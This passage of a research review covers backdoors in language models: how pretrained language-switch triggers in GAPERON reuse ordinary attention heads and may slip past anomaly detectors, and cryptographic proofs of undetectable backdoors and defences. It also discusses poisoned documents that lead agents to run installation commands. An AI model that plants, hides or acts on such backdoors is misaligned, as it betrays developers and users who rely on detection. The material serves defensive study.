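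The GAPERON models offer a more realistic test because they learned their language-switching triggers during pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines whether the triggers work through separate circuits or through ones the model already has, using versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

The study focuses on attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. To find those that matter for a trigger, the researchers used a technique called activation patching. They took English passages and added either the real three-word Latin trigger or one of ten fake ones that split into tokens in the same way. They then ran the model with a fake trigger, but replaced the output of one head with its average output under the real trigger. The effect of head l is

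Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head l replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means that this head carries information that helps to switch the language.

To find the heads that normally control language, the researchers ran the same test without a trigger, comparing passages already in French or German with English ones. They took the ten most important heads from each test and measured the overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads, whereas two lists drawn at random would usually share none. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German.

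Many of the same heads were important for Italian and Spanish, for which the models had no triggers. The backdoor therefore uses part of the models' ordinary mechanism for choosing a language. The most important shared head usually produced similar output in response to the trigger and to ordinary text in the same language.

Disabling the shared heads gave less consistent results. It made German continuations less predictable to the model, with or without the trigger, but barely affected French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models have several ways of producing French because so much of their training text was French. Switching off a few heads may therefore not stop the backdoor, and where it does have an effect, it may also damage the model's normal use of the language.

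Patching whole layers instead of single heads also showed where in the network the trigger takes effect. Information about the trigger usually gathered at its last token within the first quarter of the network. In the 24-billion-parameter model, this happened in the first four to seven layers. The later layers then carried the information forward to the heads that control language.

They conclude that anomaly detection may miss backdoors planted in pretraining, because a triggered model produces German with much the same attention heads it uses for any other German text. This overlap also raises doubt about the idea behind Keenan and colleagues' detector, that a backdoor depends mostly on weights that ordinary predictions do not need. If the trusted inputs include German text, triggered answers might correlate with them and pass as normal.

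The blind spot is still a hypothesis, since the study did not run a detector. A detector that reads the early layers might find the backdoor, because those layers respond differently to real and fake triggers. Heads that normally produce German could also reveal it by becoming active after an English passage, which is unusual unless someone has asked for a translation. The researchers suggest watching heads whose function is known, which would suit a language switch but requires some idea of the payload.

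The attention patterns that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to score candidate triggers also came from fine-tuned models and might not appear in GAPERON. Even GAPERON is an easier case than a real attack, because its developers used far more than 250 poisoned samples for each trigger. We also don't know whether a harmful payload would reuse existing mechanisms in the same way. An agent can already write installation commands, so a backdoor that produces one might need to add little beyond recognising the trigger.

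Researchers could test much of this with models that already exist. They could run an anomaly detector on GAPERON, first with only English text in the trusted set and then with French and German added, to see whether the blind spot is real. Hu and colleagues also trained an unpoisoned agent alongside their poisoned ones, so researchers have a clean model trained in nearly the same way, which a real defender would lack.

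## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

None of the detectors tested so far works on every backdoor. Proofs show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer of certain kinds of model can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. But the attackers in these proofs train the model, choose its random numbers or edit its weights. Someone who can only publish documents does none of this, and the theorem closest to their situation favours the defender.

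### Two meanings of undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formally defined undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a loan approval model. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

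The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest company's models from those of an honest one. For every test A that runs in a feasible amount of time, the difference

|Pr[A accepts an honest model] − Pr[A accepts a backdoored model]|

must be negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows, where n plays the role of the length of a cryptographic key.

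Under the black-box definition of undetectability, a tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Under the white-box definition, the tester has the complete model, which, according to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), includes every weight and the training data.

### A backdoor that works like a signature check

The black-box result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. The attacker builds a signature checker into the model and treats part of each input, σ, as a possible signature on the rest:

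backdoored model(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and the original model's answer otherwise

Here w is most of the input, and y is a small part of it that specifies the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. Intercepting some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, because each signature is valid for only one message. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, as much of modern cryptography does.

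An auditor with access to the weights might notice the checker and reject the model. But the auditor still could not find an input that activates the backdoor, because the model contains only the public key.

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains that they compiled cryptographic operations directly into the weights, aiming to prevent even someone with the weights from eliciting the payload. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability, meaning that it does not fully hide the backdoor's presence from someone who can inspect the weights.

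### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

The white-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ. The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. A dishonest trainer draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding this direction to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer.

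Telling these numbers apart from honestly chosen random ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm solves these problems. The trainer can use the client's own data and follow the prescribed algorithm exactly, so checking either would not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor's main weakness is that anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can recover the secret by subtracting one from the other.

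An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily powerful. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the 2022 backdoor. The paper's own construction gives the holder of the secret a provable advantage. It works in deep networks whose first layer is fixed, random and compresses the input, provided the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. When m is much smaller than n, no test can distinguish them much better than guessing, however much computing power it has. The backdoor only lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, and does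 not force a chosen output.

Two other groups have extended the theory to more familiar models. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) hide the backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program to conceal how it works without changing what it does. For language models, they also hide the trigger inside an ordinary-looking prompt. The guarantee applies only if honest developers obfuscate their models too. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use.

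In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) edit the final layers of trained image classifiers and cover the changes with random noise. On one standard dataset, the backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, so a customer who had the original could still see that someone had altered the weights.

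| Construction | What the attacker controls | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | Any classifier, if the tester has only query access |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random numbers used in training | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The finished model, before obfuscation | Networks that honest developers would also obfuscate |
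| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights | Trained image classifiers |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in the first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer |

### A game between attacker and defender

These theorems are about scanning a model before deployment. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied run-time monitoring, which they describe as a game:

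1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f, which answers yes or no to each input.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which gives the wrong answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must work out which.

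The defender has a chance only because the attacker does not know the trigger when choosing f. Suppose that every available function returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that returns yes only on the trigger, and an f* that returns yes only on some other random input. The backdoor would then change the answer on the trigger from yes to no. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that returns yes on one random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

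If the trigger is random and the defender has unlimited computing power, the defender can use a voting method. They use the suspect function's outputs on a small sample of ordinary inputs to predict its output on the input in question. Since the backdoored function f* rarely differs from the original f, a small sample probably contains no wrong outputs, and the prediction then matches f's output. The defender repeats this with new samples and reports a backdoor if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output.

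The defender's best possible chance of winning is about 1 − cεd, where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can give every possible combination of answers. Defence is therefore reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/d. For a network with billions of parameters, d is probably in the billions or more, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect fewer than one input in billions. A backdoor triggered by a rare string might meet this condition, but one triggered by a file path that a company's staff use every day would not.

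The general voting method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. But they prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In that proof, the attacker changes a random-looking function's answer to a single input, then obfuscates the function. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win because ε is tiny, but an efficient defender could do little better than guess at random.

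Defence is sometimes possible without learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of an unusually long series. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can detect the backdoor by counting the questions. Nobody has proved that a comparable method works for large neural networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

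Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and then asks for the sum of the two results. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time. The user can therefore repeat this with new values of u and take the most common result, which is almost always the right sum, without knowing which inputs are faulty.

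The paper proves that similar methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Their known structure lets the defender replace one question with several random ones. No known method does this for a request to write a paragraph or set up a computer.

### What an attacker with only documents can achieve

The theorems rule out a scanner that is guaranteed to work on every model from every source. They matter most to someone who downloads a model from a stranger. They do not show that a backdoor learned from a few hundred documents is undetectable, because an attacker who only supplies documents cannot choose the model's random numbers, insert a signature checker or obfuscate the result, and gradient descent determines how the weights store the backdoor.

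Kaneko proved that if an attacker can convey the rule for recognising triggers only through examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, poisoning cannot plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, then training is itself a method for learning the rule, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could use it too.

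To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table shows how often attackers' and defenders' models classified new lists correctly after training with 10,000 triggers.

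| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 numbers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attackers' models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right. They had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which someone scanning a model before deployment lacks. Given a few prompts that set off the gibberish backdoor, anyone could spot the string they share. Kaneko acknowledges that recovering a rule from examples differs from detecting a backdoor, and also tried to obtain the examples by running a trigger-search program on the weights. The program worked well for triggers made of up to eight separate strings and mostly failed at ten, but it was given the payload in advance.

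The theorem also doesn't cover some kinds of poison. It doesn't apply to the prose that taught Hu and colleagues' agents to run a command, because that prose states the rule in words instead of giving labelled examples. The indirect poisoning in *Winter Soldier* uses passages chosen to push the weights towards a secret, and Kaneko explicitly excludes training inputs optimised in this way. No known poisoning attack has used this method to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to recover, but no theorem rules it out.

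An attacker may not need cryptography to hide a backdoor from a tester who can only query the model, since even a random four-token trigger is too hard to guess. A backdoor that responded only to its exact trigger would be practically undetectable from outputs alone, though many real backdoors are less precise.

There is no proof that ordinary training hides a backdoor from someone with access to the weights, or that an efficient scan can always find one. Kalavasis and colleagues note that a simple password check is easy to see in a program's code, but a trained network has no readable line of code that contains the password. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical methods can pick out poisoned examples by their unusual internal representations. They base this judgement on experiments, not a theorem.

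The developer also has evidence that a bank in the 2022 scenario would lack: the poisoned documents themselves. The dishonest company can plant its backdoor while training on clean data, whereas an attacker who publishes documents leaves the poison in the developer's corpus. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might make detection possible even when the finished model is obfuscated.

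But searching the corpus also has a limit. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, leaving the labels correct, and the classifier then tended to see a cat in any picture with a hat. Tennis balls had a similar effect in an unaltered dataset. A poisoned document saying that a company's folders need a certain setup script would likewise be hard to distinguish from the many honest documents that say such things.

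Some assumptions make detection possible. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves that certain learning problems cannot be backdoored, and that under some conditions a form of adversarial training can reveal poison in a training set. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the feature for which one more training example changes the model most. To show how to measure this, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers on random halves of a poisoned dataset. They also developed an approximation that needs less computation, but even that has not been tested on a pretraining corpus.
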